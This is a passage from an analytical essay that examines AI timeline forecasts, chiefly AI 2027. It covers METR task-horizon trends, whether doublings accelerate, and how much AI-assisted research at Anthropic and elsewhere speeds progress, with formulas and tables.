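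Lifland first agreed that the model behaved unreasonably from such a low start, but later argued that the test had left out a necessary change. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, the length of each doubling should depend on the horizon AI has reached, not on when the forecast begins. A model that starts at 15 nanoseconds should therefore begin with much slower doublings, which shorten to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reaches 15 minutes. With that correction, the first doubling would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years.

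This answers the test well, but it shows how much the forecast depends on a number that nobody has measured. The formula only makes sense if the doubling time is 4.5 months at a 15-minute horizon and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic used a range for the initial doubling time, but until a later revision they set the shortening at exactly 10% in every superexponential run.

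### The doubling difficulty growth factor

The AI Futures Model replaces the 10% with a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, or d. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before. Growth is exponential if d is 1, superexponential if d is below 1, and subexponential if d is above 1. AI 2027's superexponential case corresponds to a d of 0.9.

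Lifland's median for d in the new model is 0.92. In the base case, where effective compute grows steadily, the horizon then reaches 250 hours after 32 months, compared with 29 at 0.9, and becomes infinite after 56 months instead of 45. If growth in effective compute slows, as the AI Futures Project expects it may, both dates move later, because doublings in the new model depend on compute rather than time. Kokotajlo reported that setting d to 1 would delay his forecast for an automated coder by five years.

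The value of 0.92 is mostly a judgement. Lifland estimated how hard each doubling would be at different task lengths, without looking at what his estimates implied for the model, and then compared them with the formula. In his estimates, doublings became noticeably easier only somewhere between weeks and months of working time. He therefore found the formula too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones, but kept it because he found no comparably simple alternative that fitted better. He also rejected values such as 0.7, partly because they fit past horizons badly.

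That mismatch has a large effect on the base case. Suppose doublings take 4.5 months until the horizon reaches a 40-hour working week, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches 250 hours after 44 months, only one month sooner than with steady doublings. It reaches the 20,000-hour threshold after 60 months, compared with 73 for steady doublings and 37 if the shortening starts at once. So most of the time saved in the table above comes from applying the 10% reduction to tasks that take minutes or hours, where Lifland's reasoning supports it least.

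### Must the horizon become infinite?

The main argument for a value below 1, which Kwa and colleagues set out in an appendix, is that the horizon must eventually become infinite. An artificial general intelligence that could do every task human experts can, with a success rate of at least 80%, would have an infinite 80% horizon, because no task would be too long for it. An exponential trend gives a finite horizon at every date, so if such a system ever exists, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some stage.

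The same reasoning applies to effective compute. If a finite amount of it is enough to build an AI with an infinite horizon, then at some point each doubling of the horizon must start to take a smaller increase in compute than the last. If d is 0.9 and the first doubling takes a 2.4-fold increase, reaching an infinite horizon takes a total increase of about 5,600-fold.

Critics can reject the first step because an AI could surpass people at everything and still have a finite horizon on METR's measure. In Ord's half-life model, any agent that has some chance of failing each minute has a finite horizon. To have an infinite horizon, an agent would have to either never fail or be able to notice and repair its failures, however long the task.

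Lifland replies with a thought experiment about human programmers working 100 times as fast as normal. The AI Futures Project counts a task as done only if the AI finishes at least as quickly as a typical human at the company, and programmers this fast could make 100 attempts in the time allowed. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, and the programmers can recognise a success, the chance that at least one works is:

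1 − (1 − p)^100

With a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds exceeds 80% if each has at least a 1.6% chance of success. With a million attempts, each needs only about a 1.6 in a million chance. A much faster mind could therefore succeed more than 80% of the time on tasks where a single attempt would nearly always fail.

The calculation works only if p stays above some minimum, however, and it isn't clear that it does. METR's task lengths come from successful attempts. Most competent people who try a task of a few hours will finish it, but most might never succeed at a task of many years. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but mathematicians had been failing to prove it for more than three centuries, so "seven years" badly understates its difficulty. If p keeps falling towards zero as tasks get longer, no fixed number of attempts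 is enough. The attempts may not be independent either. An agent that lacks a necessary idea can fail every time, as the GPT-5 agent sometimes did.

Part of this disagreement is about what a horizon measures. If it measures the intrinsic difficulty of a task, such as the number of steps, some tasks will always be too hard for any given AI, and its horizon stays finite. If it measures the range of human work that an AI can match, the horizon has no upper limit once the AI matches all of it. Lifland uses the second meaning, partly because he hasn't found a precise version of the first that could mark a very high level of capability. Kokotajlo noted that switching to exponential growth would change how he interprets horizons, and so perhaps also the horizon he requires for an automated coder. Forecasters therefore shouldn't vary the type of growth and the required horizon independently.

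Even if the horizon must become infinite, the argument doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. Suppose researchers had measured chess programs by how long a grandmaster needed to think per move to beat them. The figure would have risen for decades and then shot up to infinity soon after programs overtook the best players, without any matching jump in the quality of their play. Task horizons could likewise grow exponentially until AI is nearly as good as people at everything, and then suddenly become infinite. Lifland accepts that this is conceivable but expects the change to be more gradual.

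The argument also gives less reason to expect an early date than it seems to. If a 250-hour horizon is enough for a superhuman coder, we can't infer when one will arrive from the fact that some later system would have an infinite horizon. If a superhuman coder needs an infinite horizon, we can conclude that the trend must speed up only by assuming that such a coder will arrive.

The same problem affects the version for very large but finite horizons. Lifland suggests that a superintelligent system might have a horizon of a million years. Going from 15 minutes to a million years takes about 33 doublings, or 12 years at 4.5 months per doubling and 19 years at seven months. If other evidence pointed to superintelligence sooner than that, the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially, but the early date would then come from the other evidence.

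### Do longer tasks need fewer new skills?

A second argument comes closer to explaining why doublings would get easier. When METR published its trend in March 2025, Kokotajlo pointed out that an AI able to do tasks of one length but not longer ones must lack some skill that the longer tasks need. Going from one day to ten might take fewer new skills than going from six minutes to an hour, because anyone who can manage a project for a day already has most of the skills a ten-day project needs. If AI gains skills at a constant rate, each doubling of the horizon would then take less time than the last.

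Lifland later divided the skills into two groups. Short tasks mostly need specialised knowledge, such as how a particular programming library works. Long tasks depend more on general skills: making and revising plans, breaking work into parts, judging which approaches are promising, and noticing mistakes. A person uses these general skills repeatedly within a project, and they carry over between projects better than specialised knowledge does. Improving them should therefore help with many kinds of long tasks at once.

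In their original forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each step is between five and six doublings. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in their formula, the second step takes about 60% as long as the first, which roughly matches their guess. But the guess and the formula express the same intuition, so their agreement doesn't test it.

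METR's records are some indirect evidence that general skills matter. Kwa and colleagues classified the causes of 31 failed attempts by OpenAI's GPT-4 and 32 by its later model o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures but only two of o1's. Learning from mistakes, one of the skills on Lifland's list, improved a great deal between the two models. Poor planning or choice of tools still caused six of o1's failures, compared with four of GPT-4's, although o1's failures were on harder tasks. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early, which suggests that o1 still had trouble staying with a long task.

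One objection is that skills are matters of degree. An AI's planning can improve gradually for years, and longer projects may keep requiring better planning. If so, the AI would never finish acquiring the skills that longer projects need. Kokotajlo agreed that many skills are like this, but he didn't think it changed the conclusion much.

The supply of training data is a more practical problem. The internet has countless worked examples of ten-minute programming tasks but very few records of year-long projects that include every decision and dead end. Long tasks also provide less feedback for reinforcement learning. If the cost of an attempt rises in proportion to the length of the task, 1,000 attempts at a 15-minute task cost as much as one attempt at a 250-hour task. If the reward comes only at the end, each attempt gives the model one result to learn from, so each doubling of task length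 would halve the number of results that a given budget buys.

Supporters can answer that an AI need not practise on year-long tasks to learn how to do them, just as people need not. An engineer who leads a three-year project has usually learned to plan from shorter ones, without having finished one that long before. The main question is whether AI systems will generalise in the same way, which Lifland and Jurkovic themselves said was unclear. They noted that AI had so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do, and that each increase in horizon might require a lot of training on tasks of the new length. If so, later doublings could be harder than earlier ones, and d would be above 1.

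Fithian's difficulty curve is more direct evidence on this question than the arguments are. If longer tasks needed fewer and fewer new skills, the curve should flatten as tasks get longer. It flattens only between 2 and 30 minutes, well below the range where Lifland expects flattening. This is evidence against acceleration at horizons of hours, but the tasks weren't long enough to show what happens at weeks or months.

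### What METR's curve fits rule out

Kwa and colleagues fitted three curves to task horizons from 2019 to 2025. An exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, depending on the data and method. A straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly, so METR used an exponential. The hyperbola's poor fit seems at first to be strong evidence against superexponential growth, since a hyperbola also reaches infinity at a finite date.

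But a hyperbola is an extreme case. In its simplest form, the horizon is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before (s = 50% in the formula above). METR's comparison makes shortening of 50% implausible, but it doesn't test 5% or 10%.

A milder curve would be hard to tell from an exponential. Between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds to 59 minutes, or 10.8 doublings in six years. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the doubling time would have fallen from 10.6 months to 3.4, a large change for a forecast. Yet for models released at even intervals, an exponential would account for about 98% of the variation. An exponential fit this good is therefore no evidence against AI 2027's assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time.

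Kwa and colleagues recognised that more flexible curves could fit the data at least as well as an exponential. They considered a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon itself grows exponentially, and which includes the ordinary exponential as a special case. But they had only 12 frontier models to fit, and thought extra parameters would be more likely to fit noise than to improve the forecast. A METR researcher later added that nobody could say whether each doubling takes 10% or 20% less time than the last without relying heavily on prior beliefs.

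One critic of AI 2027 fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's horizons. Both followed the data closely, but their forecasts for 2030 were very different. In the first, each doubling took 8.4% less time than the one before, and the horizon became infinite before 2030. The second gave a horizon of only a few months in 2030.

The past trend limits which combinations of current doubling time and rate of shortening fit. If the doubling time had fallen to 4.5 months by February 2025, with each doubling shorter than the last by the proportion AI 2027 assumes, the rise from GPT-2's horizon would have taken about eight years. Steady doublings of 4.5 months would have taken four years. The rise actually took six, which fits a doubling time that fell to 4.5 months by shortening about 6% with each doubling. Six years also fits steady doublings of 6.7 months,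 or slow doublings that suddenly became faster.

Results on METR's newer tasks weakly suggest that the trend line is not straight. Switching to TH1.1 left the doubling time since 2019 unchanged, but METR described the new fit as "slightly less linear". Either a gradual change in the doubling time or a single shift would produce this.

### A curve or a step?

Recent doublings have been faster than the average since 2019, but this could be a one-time step up to a new constant rate. The most likely cause of such a step is the growth of reinforcement learning, which companies can expand quickly only until it takes up much of their training compute. Kokotajlo leaned towards this explanation in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, even though he expects superexponential growth in the long run. He noted that progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where there is no theoretical reason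 to expect superexponential growth. He still thought it plausible, though not likely, that the faster pace was the start of the final acceleration towards infinite task horizons.

Epoch AI's capabilities index supports his point about other benchmarks. Lifland expects horizons to accelerate, but he expects the index to rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute. If long tasks were becoming easier to master, horizons should have sped up more than the index in 2024, but they sped up less. A cause that affects AI progress in general explains this better.

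By November 2026, 20 months had passed since the start of the base case, long enough for the assumptions to lead to different predictions. Each calculation in the table starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The first column of predictions begins with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, and the second with o3's 50% horizon of two hours in April 2025.

| Each doubling shortens by | 80% horizon, November 2026 | 50% horizon, November 2026 |
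|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 hours | 37 hours |
| 5% | 7.5 hours | 49 hours |
| 10% | 12 hours | 74 hours |
| 15% | 27 hours | 144 hours |
| Estimate from METR's measurements | about 7 hours | about 40 hours |

The estimates best fit a pattern in which each doubling takes 0 to 5% less time than the last. They don't rule out 10%, because they are less than one doubling below its predictions and single horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two or more. The 7-hour figure is also an inference from the 50% horizon. Shortening of 15% is much harder to defend, since it predicts horizons nearly four times as long as both estimates.

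The starting rate is also uncertain, and changing it can make accelerating growth look just like steady growth. If the doubling time was five months in March 2025 and each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the 80% horizon would also have reached about seven hours by November 2026. A constant doubling time of 4.1 months gives the same result.

The record is too noisy for the models in between to help much. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 implied a doubling time of about two months, which looked like strong acceleration. The horizon then took another nine months to grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working week, or about five months per doubling. An overestimate of Opus 4.6's horizon, which Cotra declined to take literally, could explain both the apparent acceleration and the slowdown after it.

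Averages over longer periods don't show steady acceleration either. If doublings had been getting faster throughout, the doubling time from o3's horizon to a working week should have been shorter than the 89 days METR found for models released in 2024 and 2025. It was longer, at roughly 130 days. This favours a one-time speed-up over continuous acceleration, but only slightly, because the test tasks changed in between. Acceleration could also look like steady growth if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

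Kwa and colleagues recommended a change-point analysis, which tests whether a trend switches from one slope to another. This test can show that a single straight line is inadequate, but it can't establish that the slope changed abruptly, because two lines would also fit a gradual curve better than one. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare the two-line fit with a curved one and check whether the doubling time keeps falling after the supposed switch.

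Even if doublings were clearly coming faster in calendar time, that wouldn't tell us why. AI's help with research may explain part of the recent speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, and such help would make doublings come sooner without making them easier to achieve. To estimate d, researchers would need to compare horizons with effective compute, but companies don't publish enough about their training methods for outsiders to do this well.

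The difference should become easier to see in 2027. The two histories both reach an 80% horizon of about seven hours in November 2026, but a year later it would be about 54 hours with steady doublings every 4.1 months and about 207 hours on the accelerating path, a gap of almost two doublings. The corresponding 50% horizons would be roughly 300 and 1,200 hours, and to measure them METR would need many tasks that take a person months. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that by 2027 METR would have more or less given up on measuring horizons, so that nobody could tell steady growth from a rise towards infinity. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues said in the title of their update that capabilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure".

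For the base case, whether doublings speed up matters less now than in 2025, because only about five doublings remain. If the next one takes 3.6 months, the best models reach an 80% horizon of 250 hours in 18 months at a constant doubling time, or in 15 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. Under the same two assumptions, they reach Lifland's threshold of 20,000 hours in 41 months or 25 months. The choice of assumption therefore matters most for forecasts with high thresholds, which also depend most on task lengths that nobody has measured.

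## How much does AI-assisted research bring the date forward?

With the values the AI 2027 forecasters chose, AI's help with research brings the base-case date forward by 13 to 16 months. Nobody has measured that help well. The evidence of an effect is strongest for Anthropic, and by November 2026 estimates of how much AI was speeding up the company's overall progress ranged from little more than 10% to about 70%.

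### How the multiplier shortens the wait

A forecaster first works out how long the remaining progress would take at an unassisted pace, which is 45 months in the base case. The forecaster then divides each small stretch of that wait by the pace of progress at the time. If W is the unassisted wait, x is the share of the work already done, and m(x) is the pace at that point, then:

wait = W × ∫₀¹ dx / m(x)

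Suppose the pace rises geometrically, by the same factor for each equal share of the work, from m₀ to m₁. The integral then has a simple solution:

wait = W × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀)

If the pace rises from 1.1 to 5, the wait falls from 45 months to about 21, and the date moves from December 2028 to December 2026. If it rises only to 2, the wait is about 31 months and the date is October 2027. The faster path has already proved wrong, because in November 2026 the best models were still about five doublings short of the 250-hour requirement.

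AI 2027's own version is more cautious in two ways. The progress multiplier in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* applies only to algorithms, which Lifland and Jurkovic counted as half of AI progress, so a multiplier of p gives an overall pace of:

m = (1 + p) / 2

They also made the multiplier rise slowly at first. Their rule applies the geometric rise only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which is the part that AI contributes:

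p(x) = 1 + (p₀ − 1) × ((p₁ − 1) / (p₀ − 1))^x

Halfway from 1.1 to 8.5, this rule gives a multiplier of 1.87, whereas a geometric rise in the whole multiplier would give 3.06. (A bug made the April 2025 code use the steeper rise, which moved the median date about nine months earlier.)

For the starting value, Jurkovic guessed that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster. Jurkovic's median estimate for the multiplier once a superhuman coder (SC) exists was 5.5 (80% interval 2 to 20), and Lifland's was 8.5 (2.5 to 40). The table applies these SC multipliers to the base case, with the starting value fixed at 1.1.

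| Final multiplier | What rises geometrically | Wait if all progress speeds up | Wait if only algorithms speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The whole multiplier | 31 months | 36 months |
| 5 | The whole multiplier | 21 months | 28 months |
| 5 | The part above 1 | 27 months | 32 months |
| 5.5 (Jurkovic) | The part above 1 | 26 months | 32 months |
| 8.5 (Lifland) | The part above 1 | 24 months | 29 months |

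The last column of the two bottom rows is closest to what the forecasters intended. The final multiplier matters less than its wide range suggests, because the AI reaches it only at the end. Going from the bottom to the top of Lifland's interval, a 16-fold increase, shortens the wait from 37 months to 23. The starting value also matters, even though it is small. With Jurkovic's final multiplier, starting at 3% instead of 30% lengthens the wait from 28 months to 35.

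We can't yet tell from the measured horizons whether this path is right. With Jurkovic's values, the 80% horizon would have reached about 8.5 hours by November 2026, compared with about 5 hours without help from AI. The estimate from METR's measurements, about seven hours, lies between the two.

### Counting the same acceleration twice

Because the multiplier rises, even AI 2027's "exponential" case speeds up in calendar time. With Jurkovic's values, the first doubling takes 4.2 calendar months and the tenth takes 1.6. On average, each doubling is about 10% shorter than the one before, the same reduction the forecasters built into their "superexponential" case. When a simulation run includes both effects, the base-case wait falls to about 21 months.

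Adding future AI help to a past trend is reasonable if people produced that trend mostly on their own. But if AI was already helping, the measured doubling time includes the help, and a forecaster who applies the full multiplier counts it again. To avoid this, the forecaster can multiply the measured doubling time by the pace at which it was recorded, and only then divide by the future pace:

future doubling time = measured doubling time × past pace / future pace

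In March 2025, a multiplier of 1.1 raised the overall pace by only 5%, so correcting for it adds less than two months to the base-case wait. The correction matters much more for a trend measured in 2026. Suppose AI assistance made progress 1.7 times as fast while horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Without that assistance, they would have doubled every 6.1 months. A forecaster who divided 3.6 by 1.7 would predict a doubling every 2.1 months, even though AI's help had not changed.

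A forecast can also count the same evidence more than once. Lifland and Jurkovic used the faster doublings of 2024 as a reason to choose a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of seven, and again as a reason to expect superexponential growth. If AI's help caused part of that speed-up, applying the multiplier counts that part a third time. They later clarified that their probability of superexponential growth was meant to exclude AI's help, and they also have a conceptual argument for superexponential growth. This justifies having separate inputs, but a few fast doublings in 2024 still aren't separate evidence for each one.

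### Why faster coding gives a smaller gain

An AI that writes code ten times as fast doesn't make research ten times as fast. If coding takes a share c of researchers' time and AI makes it u times as fast, their work as a whole speeds up by:

1 / (1 − c + c/u)

If coding takes up half of researchers' time, speeding it up tenfold makes them only 1.8 times as fast overall, because AI hasn't sped up the other half of their work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results.

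Researchers also need computing power ("compute") to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a model in which the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour becomes 1.8 times as effective and compute stays the same, algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast. AI 2027 assumes that algorithms account for half of overall progress, so overall progress becomes about 1.2 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this only slightly, because the other half of the researchers' work would remain.

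Jurkovic made a similar allowance, guessing that a 50% rise in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by 15%. Lifland later decided that the 2025 model had not allowed enough for diminishing returns to research. In his May 2025 revision, each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress, so each equal step of progress takes more effort than the last. That change alone moved the median forecast 13 months later in the time-horizon-extension model and eight months later in the benchmarks-and-gaps model.

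The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model did, in significant part because it assumed smaller speedups before that point. Changing the multiplier shifts a long forecast more than a short one. With Lifland's final multiplier of 8.5, AI's help cuts 16 months from the 45-month base case and about 25 months from the 73-month forecast for his 20,000-hour threshold.

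Assuming a fixed share for coding may understate the gain, however, because researchers can change what they do when code takes less time to write. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to implement and now try far more ideas.

Kwa (2026) used the amount of code engineers produce to estimate how much AI increases researchers' output. Anthropic had reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa concluded that, under standard economic models, coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' effective output if each line of code was as good and concise as before. That condition is doubtful, and Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.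 Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with his conclusion.

### Trials with software developers

Randomised trials avoid having to judge productivity from lines of code. In METR's trials, experienced open-source developers list tasks they intend to do on their own projects. METR then randomly assigns each task to be done with or without AI, and the developers record how long each one takes.

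The first trial, from February to June 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. But it suggests that AI's contribution was small, and perhaps negative, for some skilled programmers when the AI 2027 forecasters were choosing a starting multiplier above 1.

METR (2026) published an update in February, based on a trial that began in August 2025. The new trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These central estimates correspond to working about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast, but neither interval rules out a slowdown.

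METR considers the new results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some of the keenest AI users didn't take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their times hard to interpret.

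Even a larger gain among these developers would not mean an equal gain in the speed of AI research. The trials measure time spent on chosen programming tasks, while the progress multiplier also depends on a research team's other work and its computing power.

### What staff say about their own speed

Surveys can cover a whole job, but people are poor judges of how long work would have taken without AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. Speed rises more than value because people use AI for some tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, a period in which METR's trial had found a slowdown. The survey and the trial involved different people and used different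 measures, but the contrast is a reason to discount the survey's figures.

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have the same weakness. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report in May and concluded that the staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers.

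Anthropic later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if taken literally, this would mean Anthropic gained as much from the model as from having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. Greenblatt thought such a large effect very unlikely.

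By October 2026, the staff's own estimate was even higher. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a way of asking that makes exaggeration harder. The median answer was 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount (Tadepalli, 2026, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*). Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers are about 1.3 times as fast with current AI as with GPT-5.2. By the same method, a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models, and Tadepalli doubts its staff would say that. But the 1.3 figure underestimates AI's total effect because it leaves out the help researchers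 already got from GPT-5.2.

The table shows what each figure would imply in Greenblatt's model if the figure applied to all of a researcher's work, experiment compute stayed on its usual path, and algorithms accounted for half of progress. The table doesn't account for new ideas becoming harder to find.

| Source of the figure | Speed of research work | Implied pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
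| Tadepalli, from OpenAI's survey | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| METR's survey, upper median for value | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| Anthropic, for Mythos | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| Polls of Anthropic's staff | 12 times | 2.5 times |

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment, METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and then judged how much of any speed-up AI had caused. METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not test the unreleased models themselves. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

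The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR dated unreleased models from when most employees could use them. The 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 is relative to the period from March 2024, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of benchmark task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

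Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. With models from every developer included, METR's estimate was 1.4 times. METR suggests that the Anthropic figure may be higher because the company's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to more complex work.

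METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and a smaller part of the acceleration in late 2025. This estimate matters more to forecasts than any other number, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

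Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Its private central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR judged in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

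In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted the assessment into an AI-driven speedup of 1.7. The same number follows if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

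They also calculate that the speedup is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The base case gives a similar result. With Jurkovic's values, the overall pace would have been 1.35 times the 2024 pace in November 2026 and 1.7 times in April 2027. As recently as August, the AI Futures Project had judged that events were moving only 70 to 90% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

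For AI to double the overall pace of progress, it would have to make research labour much more than twice as effective. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must then become four to nine times as effective, which is the square of the speedup in algorithms. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after months of fast progress labour might need to be about ten times as effective.

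Cotra notes that this fits the staff's figure of 12 well. But the tenfold estimate assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up, so it can't be evidence that AI did, and the poll is a weak check on the estimate.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli argues this is a large omission. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute from its usual level would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even without any more help from AI. Anthropic would also have had good reason to expand its experiment compute, since researchers who can code more experiments need more compute to run them.

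In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli estimates how the credit should be divided. If AI makes labour K times as effective, and the company responds by expanding experiment compute K-fold, algorithmic progress speeds up by:

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives AI 44% of the total acceleration and compute 36%, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary. If the total speedup is 1.9x, AI's direct contribution would be 1.4x instead of 1.7x.

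The calculation assumes that Anthropic could buy or reassign more compute without each additional unit costing more. If the price rose steeply, the company would have expanded its experiments less, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. Tadepalli finds that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute to restore that share to 80%. One researcher interviewed by METR described ideas and compute as the only remaining bottlenecks, which gives the argument some support. But the argument rests mainly on what Anthropic should have done, because the company hasn't published how much compute it used for experiments.

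In explaining the past year, it is fair to say that AI still caused the extra experiments, because Anthropic would not have wanted them otherwise. The distinction matters for a forecast, though, because a company can move compute into experiments only until little remains for anything else. If experiments already use half of the total, reassigning the rest can at most double the compute for experiments.

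*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that has run since 2024, offers a different explanation. Anthropic may have got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's scores on the public capabilities index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and Anthropic's scores showed a similar change only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

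This fits METR's view that other factors played a large part in late 2025, but METR thinks AI has since become the main cause. If growth has been roughly steady since the change, as nostalgebraist reads the data, AI's help must have grown about as fast as the earlier cause faded, which is possible but would be a coincidence. If Anthropic's pace keeps increasing, that would be evidence for AI's help, since a single gain from a new training method should level off. Mowshowitz reports that adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, a change well within the margin of error.

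### Google DeepMind and the task horizons

Other companies' results suggest that Anthropic's speed-up may not be typical. Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development in its safety report for Gemini 4. Tadepalli thinks Google DeepMind's results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to those METR described at Anthropic.

Tadepalli also points out that DeepMind's latest public models have largely caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If AI's help with research were decisive, a company that got less of it should have fallen further behind. This is some evidence that the help isn't decisive, but extra compute could have closed the gap, and DeepMind's competitors may still have much better unreleased models.

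Task horizons are another way to check the size of the speed-up. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours on TH1.1. If horizons had kept doubling every 131 days, the best models would have reached 37 hours a year later. Growth 1.4 times as fast, METR's figure for all developers, would have given about 80 hours, and growth 1.9 times as fast about 210. The best models reached roughly 40 hours. Horizon estimates for single models are often wrong by a factor of two, so a 1.4-fold speed-up remains possible, but a 1.9-fold speed-up across the field is much harder to reconcile with the measured horizons unless the best unreleased models are far ahead of those METR measured.

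### The saving that remains

At 3.6 months per doubling, the best models would reach the base case's 250 hours in May 2028, 18 months after November 2026. That rate already reflects any help AI gave researchers during the period METR measured, so only a further increase in that help can bring the date forward.

Suppose the measured trend already includes a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, and the overall pace rises geometrically until it reaches the level implied by Jurkovic's or Lifland's multiplier for an SC. Those multipliers, 5.5 and 8.5, correspond to overall paces of 3.25 and 4.75 times the 2024 pace. The wait then falls from 18 months to 13 with Jurkovic's multiplier, or to 11 with Lifland's. Overlooking the speedup already in the trend would cut the wait to eight months with Jurkovic's multiplier, moving the date from December 2027 to July 2027.

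## What did the 2025 dispute over the AI 2027 forecast establish?

The dispute established that errors and untested assumptions had made AI 2027's dates for a superhuman coder (SC) about two years earlier than its forecasters' own reasoning supported. With Lifland's settings in the time-horizon-extension model, fixing these problems moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The two sides never agreed on whether each doubling of the task horizon takes less time than the last, and neither had a measurement that could settle it.

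### The release and the first revision

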